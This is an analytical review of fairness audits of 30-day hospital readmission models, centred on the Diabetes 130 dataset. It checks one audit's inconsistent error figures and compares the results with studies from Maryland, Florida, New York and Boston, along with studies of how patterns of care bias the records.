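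The other three models had the same problem with younger patients. The neural network flagged nobody under 40, so it missed every early return in that band. The linear model missed 78 per cent and Naive Bayes 62 per cent. Naive Bayes did only slightly better than chance, because it flagged 32 per cent of the band, and flagging that many patients at random would miss about 68 per cent of the returns. On these figures, the models could hardly distinguish younger patients who would return early from those who would not, and lowering the threshold for them would mostly add false alarms.

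The abstract omits the age gap, reporting only that gradient boosting had a false positive rate of 4 per cent both below and above the age of 40. The full results give 3 per cent below 40 and 4, 14 and 1 per cent for the three older bands. Equal rates would have offered little reassurance anyway, because a model that flags only 4 per cent of a group has few chances to raise a false alarm, and over half of gradient boosting's flags among younger patients were wrong. The abstract also gives a false discovery rate of 7 per cent for Asian patients, but the results give zero for them and 7 per cent for Caucasian patients.

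### Is gradient boosting the most equitable?

A model can have low error rates without having equal ones, and Al-Zanbouri and colleagues mostly argue from low ones. Their own results give a different ranking if the test is equality. This table shows the distance, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest false negative rates across groups:

| Model | By sex | By race | By age |
|---|---|---|---|
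| Naive Bayes | 2 | 12 | 32 |
| Linear model | 0 | 6 | 67 |
| Gradient boosting | 2 | 20 | 82 |
| Neural network | 2 | 22 | 89 |

The linear model is the most even by sex and race, and Naive Bayes by age. But Naive Bayes missed 30 per cent of early returns even in its best age band. Gradient boosting has the most even false negative rates by race if one excludes the Asian and "other" categories, each about 1 per cent of the data. Its rates for the remaining three groups lie within two points of each other. But its age gap is the second widest of the four models, and it is hard to call a model the most equitable when it misses 93 per cent of one age group's returns and 11 per cent of another's.

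Al-Zanbouri and colleagues switch to a different standard to pick the best model for each group, the share of the group that the model flags. But flagging more people helps a group only if the model flags patients who will be readmitted. Naive Bayes ranks best by this standard among patients under 40, although 69 per cent of its flags in that group were wrong.

### The patients who never came back

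More than half the encounters in the Diabetes 130 file have no recorded readmission. Al-Zanbouri and colleagues removed these, along with records that lacked a race or a diagnosis, and kept 45,715. Every remaining encounter was followed by a readmission, either within 30 days or later, so their models learned to separate early readmissions from late ones. A hospital needs to separate patients who will return within 30 days from everyone else, and at discharge it doesn't know which patients will return at all.

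A false positive in the audit is therefore a patient whom the model flagged and who came back after, say, 45 days. That patient might well have benefited from a nurse's call. The data leave out flagged patients who stay well at home, who are the false positives that would waste a hospital's time.

The task's definition has less effect on the false negative rate, because the rate is calculated from the same early returns in both tasks. But a model trained on a different comparison learns different weights. Earlier admissions are usually the strongest predictor, but they are probably also common among late returners, so they should be much less useful for distinguishing early from late returns.

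Leaving out patients who never return can also create an age gap where none existed. Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients go home. In each group, 100 return within 30 days, and another 300 younger patients and 100 older ones return later. Both groups have a 30-day readmission rate of 10 per cent, but early returns make up 25 per cent of all returns in the younger group and 50 per cent in the older one. A model trained only on returning patients would learn that older age predicts an early return. It would flag older patients more often and miss more of the younger patients who return early, even though both groups have the same 30-day risk.

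The low false discovery rates also depend on the selection. In the audit, gradient boosting missed 31 per cent of early returns and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of other patients. Suppose it kept those error rates among patients like Nakatani and Hashimoto's, 9 per cent of whom returned within 30 days. Out of 1,000 such patients, it would catch 62 of the 90 who returned early and wrongly flag about 46 of the other 910. More than 40 per cent of its flags would then be wrong, compared with 6 or 7 per cent in the audit.

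Even that is far too optimistic for this dataset. Patro and colleagues tested a model that combines the tabular records with text. When they set it to catch 80 per cent of readmissions, only 16 per cent of its flags were correct.

### What share of the audit's patients returned early?

The published error rates for a group are enough to work out how many of its patients were early returners, and this gives a check on the data behind them. The flagged share multiplied by one minus the false discovery rate is the share of the group that the model correctly flagged. Those patients are all the early returners except the ones it missed. Dividing by one minus the false negative rate therefore gives the share of early returners in the whole group:

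share returning early = flagged share × (1 − false discovery rate) / (1 − false negative rate)

Gradient boosting's error rates imply that early returns make up about 51 per cent of the data for women (0.37 × 0.93 / 0.68) and about 50 per cent for men. But Al-Zanbouri and colleagues describe a dataset with roughly three late returns for each early one, so early returns should make up about 24 per cent of it, less than half the implied share.

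The results by age are stranger. For comparison, the last column of the table below gives each age group's actual 30-day readmission rate, calculated from all encounters in the test data of *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026). That study kept patients with no readmission.

| Age | Early returners implied by the audit | Returned within 30 days, out of all encounters |
|---|---|---|
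| Under 40 | 26% | 12.4% |
| 40–59 | 44% | 9.9% |
| 60–79 | 69% | 11.9% |
| 80 and over | 40% | 13.1% |

The two columns have different denominators, so their levels should differ, but their patterns by age should not differ this much. In Zhang and Chu's data, patients under 40 are readmitted early slightly more often than those aged 60 to 79. In the audit's test data, early readmission was more than twice as common in the older group.

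Rounding cannot explain this. Its effect is largest for patients under 40, where the calculation divides one small number by another and the true share of early returners could be anywhere from 21 to 32 per cent. A second method avoids that division by adding the early returners among flagged patients to those among unflagged patients, using the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged patients who returned early. This gives 27 per cent. The neural network flagged nobody under 40, so its false omission rate for that band, also 27 per cent, is simply the share of early returners. In the other three age bands, the two methods agree to within about a percentage point.

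An overall share of one half suggests that someone balanced the data before testing, perhaps by copying early returns or creating artificial ones. Al-Zanbouri and colleagues do not mention balancing or explain the mismatch, and simple copying would not be enough to explain it. Raising early returns from 24 to 50 per cent of all returns by copying would roughly triple the ratio of early to later returns in every age band. Before the copying, early returns would then have made up only about 10 per cent of returns among patients under 40. That is impossible if 12.4 per cent of all encounters in this band end in an early return, because returns would outnumber encounters.

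Artificial records could distort ages in another way, but this would explain only part of the audit's age pattern. SMOTE usually gives an artificial patient an age between those of two real ones, which would crowd early readmissions into the middle of the age range, as in the audit. It should also make the 60–79 band larger, but that band is too small, with 35 per cent of the audit's records compared with 48 per cent of Zhang and Chu's. The audit has too many patients both under 40 and over 80. The racial and sex groups are about the right size, so something probably went wrong in the handling of age in particular, though the paper gives no way to tell what.

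This odd mixture probably explains part of the age gap in false negatives. When 69 of every 100 patients aged 60 to 79 in the data are readmitted early, a model is likely to flag most of that age group and miss few early readmissions. Real readmission rates differ by only about three percentage points between age groups, so a hospital's model would have no such basis for flagging most patients in one group.

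### Recall of 99.8 per cent

The audit's overall scores conflict with its results by group. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of actual positive cases that a model identifies. Al-Zanbouri and colleagues report a recall of 0.998 for gradient boosting. The same model missed 32 per cent of early returns among women and 30 per cent among men, which puts its overall recall at about 0.69. The two figures cannot describe the same predictions. Treating late returns as the positive outcome would give a recall of about 0.95, which still does not match the reported figure.

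The reported F1 scores of all four models also don't match their reported precision and recall. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Gradient boosting's precision of 0.815 and recall of 0.998 give an F1 of 0.90, but the paper reports 0.843.

Precision, recall and accuracy together also determine the share of positive outcomes in the test data, which should be the same for all four models if they were tested on the same patients. The reported scores imply 69 per cent for the neural network, 73 for the linear model, 78 for gradient boosting and 89 for Naive Bayes. Of the three measures, only accuracy agrees with the results by group, which work out at 82 per cent for gradient boosting. The group tables are therefore a more believable record of what the software produced than the precision and recall figures, though this does not show that the test data were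 sound.

The group results are also too good for this dataset. Catching 69 per cent of early returns while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of other patients gives a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Chowdhury and colleagues, whose boosted model was among the best on this dataset, reached 0.62 on the hospital's version of the task. If anything, early and late returners should be harder to tell apart, since both groups were ill enough to come back. Al-Zanbouri and colleagues describe generating predictions for the entire dataset and do not mention holding any records back for testing. But testing on the training data raised Salim and Ibrahim's AUROC by only 0.024, so this alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, although balancing the data before testing could.

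### Later results on the same dataset

Five months after the audit, Raza, Shaban-Nejad and colleagues (2024) repeated it as a case study in *Exploring Bias and Prediction Metrics to Characterise the Fairness of Machine Learning*. They used the same 45,715 records and three of the four models, leaving out gradient boosting, and called the neural network the most equitable. They gave no results by age, the attribute on which the neural network had done worst.

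The F1 scores reported by Raza and colleagues do follow from their precision and recall, but several of the underlying numbers have changed. Recall for Naive Bayes fell from 0.989 to 0.823, while its accuracy stayed at 0.740. The neural network's false positive rate for women rose from 6 to 16 per cent, which would mean it wrongly flagged women more than twice as often as men. The 16 per cent is probably a misprint, because the other figures in the same row imply a rate of about 4 per cent and the linear model's rate for women also rose by exactly ten points. The neural network's reported recall of 0.987 still contradicts the finding that it missed about 30 per cent of early returns. Because Raza and colleagues reused the audit's selection of patients, agreement between the two papers does not independently support either.

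Zhang and Chu's November 2026 paper is a better test. They examined whether the number format a computer uses can change the result of a fairness audit, and diabetic readmission was one of their four tasks. They trained on 79,405 encounters and tested on 19,938, with no patient in both sets, and flagged patients whose scores fell in the top tenth of the training data. Their boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.681, similar to results from other careful work on the dataset.

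The audit measured disparity by the equalized-odds gap. This is the difference between the highest and lowest groups' false positive rates, or the same difference for the share of readmissions correctly predicted, whichever is larger.

| Model | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7 points | 7.6 points | 8.4 points |
| Neural network | 1.5 points | 7.1 points | 16.6 points |
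| Boosted trees | 1.1 points | 4.5 points | 17.8 points |

Age again produces the widest gap in every model and sex the narrowest. For boosted trees, the gap by age is 18 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 8 to 30. It must be a gap in the share of early returns caught, because the model flagged at most about 13 per cent of any age group, too few for false positive rates to differ by 18 points. Some gap between the best and worst of four groups would appear by chance, but rarely one this large when each age band had at least 162 early returns.

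The audit's equivalent figure for gradient boosting is 82 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Zhang and Chu flagged far fewer patients, and a model that catches a small share of returns overall leaves less room for groups to differ. An equalized-odds gap also has no direction, so it does not show whether younger patients are the ones the model misses. Not every readmission model has a gap by age. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026), which used a different hospital database covering all diagnoses, found false negative rates of about 38 to 39 per cent in every age group.

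The racial result is much less certain. The interval for boosted trees runs from 4 to 26 points, mainly because some groups had so few readmissions. Zhang and Chu left Asian patients out of the error rates because only 13 of that group's 141 encounters ended in readmission within 30 days, so the later data provide no support for the audit's 12 per cent false negative rate for Asian patients. The audit also found near-equal error rates for African American and Caucasian patients. This is plausible because their readmission rates in Zhang and Chu's test data were similar, at 12.0 and 11.7 per cent, but an error gap of several points remains possible.

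When Zhang and Chu retrained their neural network from a new random starting point, 8 per cent of its decisions on the diabetes data changed. Across their four tasks, gaps between groups changed by up to 5.9 points. So differences of a point or two, like those between the audit's models by sex, are too small to rank one model above another.

Two of the audit's findings are still useful as leads. Independent evidence supports the small difference by sex. The age gap is worth checking in any new model, especially for patients under 40, though neither its size nor its direction is established for real discharges. The ranking of the four models, the low false discovery rates and the apparent advantage for Asian patients are not safe to use. The audit's own results contradict its precision and recall figures, so those are not safe to use either.

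## Do other readmission models show the same pattern?

Other readmission models show no single pattern. In the largest study, of all types of adult inpatients in Maryland and Florida, every tool missed a larger share of readmissions among white patients than among Black patients, and raised more false alarms about Black patients. A model built on records from one Boston hospital had almost the same error rates for every race, sex and age group. Neither study looked at diabetic patients separately. Of these studies, only the Boston one reports errors by age, and it found no gap like the large one in the Diabetes 130 data.

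### Three tools in two states

Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, tested three established tools on 10.6 million discharges from 2016 to 2019, 1.9 million in Maryland and 8.7 million in Florida. The records cover more than 97 per cent of discharges in each state and link each patient's stays at different hospitals, so they include readmissions to a different hospital, which the Diabetes 130 data often miss. The researchers counted only unplanned readmissions.

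LACE is a points score that a nurse can work out by hand. It is named after its four inputs, which *Predicting all‐cause readmissions using electronic health record data from the entire hospitalization* (2016) lists as length of stay, acute admission, comorbidity and emergency department visits. LACE measures comorbidity with the Charlson index, a weighted count of serious illnesses. Patients with 10 or more points count as high risk.

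The HOSPITAL score uses haemoglobin and sodium levels at discharge, discharge from a cancer service, any procedure during the stay, whether the admission was urgent, admissions in the previous year, and length of stay. The state records have no laboratory results, so Wang and colleagues dropped haemoglobin and sodium and set the high-risk cut-off at 5 points.

The third tool is the measure Medicare uses to compare hospitals' readmission rates. It uses age and more than 100 variables for medical conditions. Wang and colleagues removed the part that reflects the hospital and applied the rest to medical patients only, leaving out surgical, heart, lung and neurological cases. They ran it once with its published weights and once with weights re-estimated on half of these patients and tested on the other half. The measure has no cut-off for individuals, so they chose the threshold that maximised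 the sum of sensitivity and specificity. That threshold flags far more people than the points scores do, so the Medicare measure misses fewer readmissions but raises more false alarms.

| Tool and state | False negative rate, white | False negative rate, Black | False positive rate, white | False positive rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 72% | 63% | 11% | 16% |
| LACE, Florida | 71% | 60% | 12% | 18% |
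| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 75% | 69% | 10% | 12% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 71% | 59% | 12% | 14% |
| Medicare as published, Maryland | 34% | 24% | 43% | 54% |
| Medicare as published, Florida | 47% | 28% | 34% | 47% |
| Medicare retrained, Maryland | 31% | 26% | 31% | 35% |
| Medicare retrained, Florida | 41% | 28% | 30% | 38% |

The gap runs in the same direction in all eight rows. In Maryland, retraining on local data cut the gap in false negatives from 10 points to 5 and raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.74. In Florida, it cut the gap from 18 points to 13 and raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.69 (the gaps in both states come from unrounded rates). Every tool missed a smaller share of readmissions among patients from low-income neighbourhoods, by 3 to 7 points.

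Wang and colleagues' comparison of LACE's false negative rates in Maryland covers roughly 115,000 readmissions of white patients and 80,000 of Black patients, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of even half a percentage point. They report a p-value of 0.41 for the gap, which would make it look like chance, but that can't be right for a comparison of individual discharges.

### Does LACE treat white patients unfairly?

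On false negative rates alone, white patients lose out. But LACE's AUROC in Maryland was 0.68 for both groups, so it ranked patients equally well within each. What differed was how many it flagged. The published rates can be turned into numbers of patients:

| Per 1,000 discharges in Maryland | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted | 111 | 128 |
| Flagged by LACE | 129 | 186 |
| Flagged and readmitted | 31 | 47 |
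| Readmitted but not flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 24% | 25% |

LACE missed the same number of readmissions in each group, and about a quarter of the patients it flagged in each group were readmitted. These results would largely satisfy a hospital that wants a flag to carry the same risk for everyone, but not one that wants to catch the same share of each group's readmissions, because those shares differed by almost 10 points. When one group has more patients with high scores, a single cut-off usually catches more of its readmissions and also raises more false alarms in it.

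In Florida, LACE missed a smaller share of readmissions among Black patients than among white patients. But Black patients were readmitted more often than white patients whether or not LACE flagged them, which suggests that it understated their risk. Among flagged patients, about 32 per cent of Black patients were readmitted, compared with 27 per cent of white patients. Among those not flagged, the figures were 13 and 12 per cent.

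The published Medicare weights had a similar problem. Among Florida's medical patients, they produced an average predicted risk of 10.1 per cent for white patients and 10.9 per cent for Black patients. After retraining, the averages were 16.0 and 18.9 per cent. If the retrained figures are close to the truth, the published version understated risk by about six points for white patients and eight for Black patients. Yet the published version also had the widest gap in false negatives, to white patients' disadvantage. Without more evidence, I would not use any of these false negative gaps to infer which group's risk a tool underestimates.

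Wang and colleagues also report better calibration for white patients, but their evidence shows only that the tools made more wrong predictions about Black patients, largely because the tools flagged more of them and most flags are wrong. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. For LACE in Maryland it was 0.18 for white patients and 0.22 for Black patients. All 40 Brier scores in the paper equal, to two decimal places, the share of yes-or-no predictions that were wrong, which is what the formula gives when someone enters flags instead of probabilities. Assigning every Maryland patient the average risk of 11.3 per cent would score 0.10, better than any of the tools.

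Age may account for part of the racial gap. White patients were on average seven years older than Black patients in Maryland and twelve years older in Florida. Wang and colleagues do not report errors by age or sex. They attribute the gap to differences in how readily the groups use hospital care.

### The gap changes from hospital to hospital

Wang and colleagues plotted each hospital separately and found wide variation within each state. Under LACE and the published Medicare measure, most Maryland hospitals followed the statewide pattern, with more missed readmissions among white patients and more false alarms among Black patients. Florida's hospitals varied more, and more of them had very large gaps between the two groups. The HOSPITAL score came closest to equal error rates in both states.

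The gaps shrank as the proportion of Black patients rose. In Maryland this was clearest in hospitals where more than half the patients were Black. In Florida hospitals above that level, the gap reversed for LACE and the HOSPITAL score. The gap for the Medicare measure widened again above 60 per cent, but few hospitals are in that range. The smooth trend comes partly from counting the same hospitals repeatedly, since a hospital with 60 per cent Black patients is also in the "at least 20 per cent" group.

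Maryland's hospitals with more than 70 per cent Black patients were in poor neighbourhoods, and both Black and white patients there had above-average readmission rates, so equal error rates did not mean better care.

*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* gives some support to the direction of the statewide results. It examined a model that predicts unplanned hospital stays and emergency visits across a patient population, not only after discharge. The model correctly predicted the largest share of both among African American patients. For emergency visits, it predicted the smallest share among Hispanic patients and those of other races, two groups that a Black-white comparison leaves out.

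### Almost no gaps at one Boston hospital

*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* used MIMIC-IV, a research database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its gradient boosting model used 26 predictors. The model was trained on earlier admissions and tested on the latest 62,285, with an AUROC of 0.689.

The model missed 38.6 per cent of white patients' readmissions and 38.7 per cent of Black patients'. The study's main racial gap, about 3 points, is between Asian patients (37.2 per cent) and patients of other or unknown race (40.5 per cent). Those two groups had only about 350 and 740 readmissions, assuming they were readmitted at the hospital's overall rate, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. Miss rates differed by less than 2 points across five age bands and by 0.6 points between men and women.

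The Black-white comparison is more precise, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points either way. That is enough to rule out a gap as large as the smallest one Wang and colleagues found, which was 5 points for the retrained Medicare measure in Maryland.

The hospital itself is the most likely reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues found that gaps varied widely between hospitals using the same tool, so it is not surprising that one hospital has almost no gap. Unlike the Boston figure, a statewide figure also combines patients from hospitals with different populations and readmission rates.

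The Boston records also leave out readmissions to other hospitals. Yan (2025), in a Duke University dissertation, describes how this can bias a model when some groups get more of their care elsewhere. If Black patients in Boston returned to other hospitals more often than white patients, the model could look equally accurate for both groups and still miss more of the Black patients who needed help. The state databases avoid most of this problem, though they leave out care that patients get in another state, as many Marylanders do.

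The choice of predictors explains less. Earlier admissions carried about four times as much weight as the next-highest predictor in the Boston model. But the HOSPITAL score also includes them, and it still had false negative gaps of 7 points in Maryland and 12 in Florida.

Differences in method do not easily explain the results either. The Boston study and the retrained Medicare measure used the same rule to set the threshold, and both learned from local data. Retraining narrowed the gap in Florida, but only to 13 points. Gradient boosting does not guarantee even results, since Zhang and Chu's boosted trees had an 18-point gap by age on the Diabetes 130 data. Running LACE on the Boston records, or the Boston model on the Maryland records, would separate the effect of the hospital from that of the model.

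The false negative rates across all 16 groups by race, age, sex and insurance vary no more than they would if patients had been sorted into groups at random. This is another reason for caution, because such similar rates are unexpected when adults under 50 and those over 85 come to hospital for very different reasons. The similarity may be a real feature of this hospital, and other researchers can check because the study's code is public.

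### New York, and the trouble with counting everyone

*Disparities in Hospital Readmissions and Lack of Fairness* (Shih, Wojtusiak and Durbha, George Mason University, 2023) used 1.95 million New York hospital stays from 2016. Women had 15 per cent lower odds of readmission than men, and Black patients had 30 per cent higher odds. The models ranked patients by risk more accurately among women than among men, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.67. By race, AUROC was highest for Asian patients, at 0.74, compared with 0.68 for white patients.

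Shih and colleagues conclude that the models passed on existing disparities without adding new ones. Their results can't establish that the models added none, because they include no false negative or false positive rates. A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss far more readmissions in one of them, as LACE did in Maryland. Shih and colleagues also found most of the models poorly calibrated and judged them unusable in practice.

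Childbirth may explain part of the difference by sex. The New York data include all adult stays, and young women who have just given birth seldom return within a month. A model can easily give them low scores, which raises the AUROC for women without improving the model's ranking of women with heart failure. This would matter much less among diabetic inpatients, two thirds of whom are over 60 in the Diabetes 130 data. Gaps measured across all inpatients therefore may not hold for patients with diabetes, even in the same hospital.

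### Models built for diabetic patients

Rubin and colleagues report accuracy by whether diabetes was the main diagnosis, but not by race, sex or age, although they had enough data to measure group differences. Of their 8,054 patients at Boston Medical Center, 40 per cent were Black, 24 per cent white and 12.5 per cent Hispanic, and 47 per cent were women. At the overall readmission rate, there would be about 600 readmissions among Black patients and almost 400 among white patients, enough to estimate each group's false negative rate to within about five percentage points.

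Their AUROCs, 0.837 and 0.822, are also too high to expect from predictions made at discharge. One predictor is whether the patient had an outpatient visit within 30 days of going home, which nobody knows on the day of discharge. A patient readmitted on day five has had little time for such a visit, so the predictor partly reveals the outcome.

An earlier model by Rubin, the Diabetes Early Readmission Risk Indicator (DERRI), avoids this by using information available at admission. Its AUROC was 0.69. *Qualitative Assessment of a Novel Intervention to Reduce Hospital Readmission Risk* lists some of its ten inputs: employment, insulin use before admission, complications in the large blood vessels, laboratory results and a recent hospital discharge. The DiaTOHC trial used DERRI to choose its patients, so DERRI's errors have already affected who was considered for extra help. PaTH Network (2022)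 describes a successor that uses records from five health systems, and this larger project would be a good opportunity to publish errors by group.

Hasan, Rahman and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim about fairness in diabetic readmission in *Addressing Algorithmic Bias in Diabetes Care*, a workshop paper at a data-mining conference. They combined four neural networks and trained them on the Diabetes 130 data with methods meant to equalise results between groups. They report an AUROC of 0.923, an 85 per cent reduction in demographic disparities, and a 23.7 per cent fall in readmissions during a six-month pilot in three health systems.

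The AUROC that Hasan and colleagues report is very hard to believe. Careful work on the same file reaches about 0.68, and *A hybrid ML-PBPK digital twin framework for clinically interpretable readmission risk* puts most machine-learning models for diabetic readmission between 0.60 and 0.70. Hasan and colleagues report an 18.5 per cent improvement over a random forest, which implies that the random forest scored about 0.78. Nakatani and Hashimoto's random forest scored 0.62. Because even the simple comparison model did far better than it should, the high scores probably come from the test data rather than the new design.

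The 85 per cent reduction is hard to interpret without the size of the original gap. Hasan and colleagues report that all their fairness measures were below 5 per cent after the correction. A gap that ended just under 5 points would have started at about 33, while one that ended at 1 point would have started at about 7. They do not name the groups or give error rates for each group in the abstract.

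Deciding who has diabetes is also difficult. In *Assessing the Impact of Computable Type 2 Diabetes Phenotypes*, Sood, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied five definitions to 15,338 Johns Hopkins patients whose records contained some sign of type 2 diabetes. Four of the definitions were common ones, and Johns Hopkins had developed the fifth for itself. Only 36 per cent of the patients met all five, and 15 per cent met none. The definition that gave the best predictions of hospital admission within the same year gave the worst predictions for the following year.

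The racial mix barely changed, with Black patients making up between 51.7 and 53.3 per cent under every definition. This is only mildly reassuring, because two definitions can have the same share of Black patients and still include different people with different risks. Sood and colleagues did not compare errors by race in that study. Their 2026 paper on data quality and definitions of type 2 diabetes does examine racial disparities, but it covers the use of care in general, not returns to hospital within 30 days.

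### How much of the evidence is about diabetes?

Most of this evidence is not specific to diabetic patients. The studies of Maryland, Florida, New York and the Boston hospital cover more than 12 million hospital stays for all diagnoses. The group error rates for diabetic patients all come from one file of 101,766 encounters, which ends in 2008, and the rates Al-Zanbouri and colleagues report have the faults already described. Wang and colleagues' records from Maryland and Florida are a better source. If patients with diabetes account for 30 per cent of discharges in those states, as they do nationally, the records contain about three million of their stays. The records also include the diagnosis codes needed to find them.

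In the table, FNR is the false negative rate. The measures differ too much to rank the studies by the size of their gaps.

| Study | Population | Attribute | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, LACE | All diagnoses, Maryland | Race | FNR, white and Black | 72% and 63% |
| Wang and colleagues, LACE | All diagnoses, Florida | Race | FNR, white and Black | 71% and 60% |
| Wang and colleagues, retrained Medicare measure | Medical patients, Maryland | Race | FNR, white and Black | 31% and 26% |
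| Wang and colleagues, retrained Medicare measure | Medical patients, Florida | Race | FNR, white and Black | 41% and 28% |
| *An Integrated Framework* | All diagnoses, one Boston hospital | Race | FNR, white and Black | 38.6% and 38.7% |
| *An Integrated Framework* | All diagnoses, one Boston hospital | Age | FNR, highest and lowest of five bands | 39.1% and 37.6% |
| *An Integrated Framework* | All diagnoses, one Boston hospital | Sex | FNR, men and women | 39.1% and 38.5% |
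| Shih and colleagues | All diagnoses, New York | Sex | AUROC, women and men | 0.71 and 0.67 |
| Shih and colleagues | All diagnoses, New York | Race | AUROC, Asian and white | 0.74 and 0.68 |
| Al-Zanbouri and colleagues, gradient boosting | Diabetic patients who returned at some point | Race | FNR, Caucasian and African American | 32% and 30% |
| Al-Zanbouri and colleagues, gradient boosting | Diabetic patients who returned at some point | Age | FNR, under 40 and 60–79 | 93% and 11% |
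| Al-Zanbouri and colleagues, gradient boosting | Diabetic patients who returned at some point | Sex | FNR, women and men | 32% and 30% |
| Zhang and Chu, boosted trees | Diabetic patients, 130 hospitals | Race | Equalized-odds gap | 4.5 points |
| Zhang and Chu, boosted trees | Diabetic patients, 130 hospitals | Age | Equalized-odds gap | 17.8 points |
| Zhang and Chu, boosted trees | Diabetic patients, 130 hospitals | Sex | Equalized-odds gap | 1.1 points |
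| Rubin and colleagues | Diabetic patients, one Boston hospital | None | AUROC by type of diagnosis only | Not reported |

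## How do patterns of care turn into differences in prediction?

Readmission models learn from records of care, and two people with the same illness can leave very different records. In the US, Black patients come to hospital in emergencies more often than white patients, which tends to raise their predicted risk. But their returns are also more likely to be missing from the data, because emergency doctors admit them less often and keep them for observation more often, and because they more often go back to a different hospital. This makes their risk look lower than it is. In a single hospital's records, returns to other hospitals could lower Black patients' readmission rate by about half a percentage point more than white patients'. The extra observation stays probably have a smaller effect. Care that patients never sought could matter more, but it isn't in hospital records.

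### Counting visits instead of illness

In Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues' national study of diabetes, the patient had already been in hospital during the previous year in 46.1 per cent of Black patients' index admissions, compared with 41.4 per cent for white patients, 40.4 per cent for Hispanic patients and 36.2 per cent for Asian patients. An earlier admission multiplied the odds of readmission by 1.58, more than heart failure or kidney disease did. The difference in earlier admissions between Black and white patients raises Black patients' average odds of readmission by only about 2 per cent, but one earlier admission can determine whether the software flags a patient near the threshold.

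Two women with diabetes and equally severe heart failure can receive different risk scores because their care differs. The first sees a clinic nurse every month, and the nurse adjusts her medicines when her weight goes up. The second has no regular doctor, and last year she waited until she could hardly breathe and spent four days in hospital. In Ebrahim's model, each admission in the past year multiplies the odds of return by about 1.46. If the first woman scores 9 per cent, the second scores 12.6 per cent because of her admission, and a 10 per cent threshold flags only the second.

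The second woman's higher score may be right as a forecast, since she still has no clinic to go to, but it is wrong as a measure of illness because the two women are equally ill. Counting earlier admissions does the most harm to patients who avoid both the clinic and the hospital. With no earlier admissions, such a patient gets the same low score as the woman whose nurse sees her every month.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, give yearly averages for insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital:

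| Average per patient | White | Black | Black relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 | 0.87 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 | 1.84 |
| Hospital admissions | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1.44 |

Black patients had 58 per cent more illnesses than white patients but 84 per cent more emergency visits, so a score that counts emergency visits, as LACE does, will tend to overstate how much sicker they are. They had only about 44 per cent more hospital admissions, so a count of admissions may slightly understate the difference. The direction of the error therefore depends on which visits a model counts, although these are rough comparisons of averages and most of the patients did not have diabetes.

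A simple count of earlier admissions also leaves out the reason for each stay. In Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues' data, the most common reason for admission was osteoarthritis among white patients and heart failure among Black patients. Hospitals had planned 16.5 per cent of stays for white patients and 12.6 per cent for Black patients. If earlier admissions followed the same pattern, a model that gives a knee replacement the same weight as a heart failure crisis will overstate risk for white patients and understate it for Black patients.

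### Returns that never enter the data

A readmission enters the data only if the patient seeks care, a doctor admits them as an inpatient, and the data cover that hospital.

The first condition is the hardest to study. Obermeyer and colleagues list reasons why even insured patients stay away from care, including transport, work, childcare and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white primary care provider. Those assigned a Black provider accepted more of the preventive care they were offered, so money and distance can't be the whole explanation. Neither the list nor the trial shows how many people with diabetes needed to return to hospital but stayed at home. Those people appear in a model's training data as successful discharges.

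The evidence on emergency department admissions is better. *Analysis of Consistency in Emergency Department Physician Variation in Propensity for Admission* (Khidir, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021) studied 4.6 million emergency visits by Medicare patients aged 66 and over. After adjustment for diagnosis, age and other illnesses, doctors admitted 36.0 per cent of white patients, 33.6 per cent of Asian patients, 31.1 per cent of Hispanic patients and 30.2 per cent of Black patients. They admitted 36.8 per cent of men and 33.7 per cent of women. The study left out visits within 30 days of an earlier one, so it excludes many of the returns relevant to readmission. Doctors may also be more cautious with someone who has just left hospital.

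Some of the racial gap in admissions may reflect milder complaints, since people without a family doctor often use the emergency department for ordinary problems. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) paired Black and white patients of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and triage score, a nurse's rating of urgency. Among the paired patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, doctors admitted 37.7 per cent of white patients and 35.0 per cent of Black patients, a gap of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 15 before pairing. Most of the original gap therefore came from differences in age, complaint and urgency.

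*Trends of Racial/Ethnic Differences in Emergency Department Care Outcomes Among Adults* (Zhang, Carabello and colleagues, 2020) used a national survey of emergency visits from 2005 to 2016. It found that Black patients were 10 per cent less likely than white patients to be admitted, but 1.26 times as likely to die in the emergency department or the hospital, so milder illness does not fully explain their lower admission rate. Asian patients were more likely than white patients to be admitted, and Hispanic patients were about as likely.

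Beth Israel Deaconess is also the hospital whose readmission model had almost identical error rates for Black and white patients. The audit calculated those rates by comparing the model's flags with recorded readmissions. If doctors there sent home some Black patients when they would have admitted white patients in the same condition, the audit counted those Black patients as not readmitted, and equal error rates could not reveal the difference in care.

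Doctors can also keep a patient in hospital under observation without admitting them. The patient may spend a day or two in an ordinary ward, but Medicare pays for the stay as outpatient care and does not count it as a readmission. *Evidence of Racial and Geographic Disparities* (Wright, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 3.6 million observation stays and short admissions among Medicare patients over 65. Within the same hospital, Black patients were 3.9 percentage points more likely than white patients to be under observation rather than admitted, and women were 5.3 points more likely than men, while age made no difference.

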